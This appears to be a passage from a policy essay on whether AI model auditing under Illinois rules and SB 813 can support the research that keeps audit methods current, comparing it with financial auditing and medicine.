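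An auditing profession cannot easily do without researchers either. An AI evaluator's procedures go out of date as the models change, whereas a financial auditor can reuse many procedures from year to year. For example, a checklist that set the token budget too low would have missed every successful attack on AISI's simulated company network. Someone has to notice such failures and change the checklist. In medicine, practitioners follow guidelines and researchers test and replace them, often in the same hospital.

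The main question is whether AI auditing would support researchers who develop better methods. A developer can meet Illinois's requirements by paying for an annual compliance report, and neither the developer nor its auditor has to pay for a better method. Philanthropists and governments would still have to fund that work. They might decide that the problem was solved once companies were passing their audits, and research would then decline even as the auditing profession grew. SB 813 offers some protection against this because it requires verification organisations to have expertise in choosing metrics and methods, and the state to convene working groups on standards.

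The Illinois audits will produce useful evidence. Each report must list the participants, describe the methods and carry the lead auditor's signature, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. If the first reports, in 2028 or soon after, come mostly from accountants who follow one another's templates, the case for a profession will be strong. If the auditors depend on methods that evaluation researchers recently developed, and publish enough for those researchers to criticize them, practitioners will still help decide what counts as a good answer.
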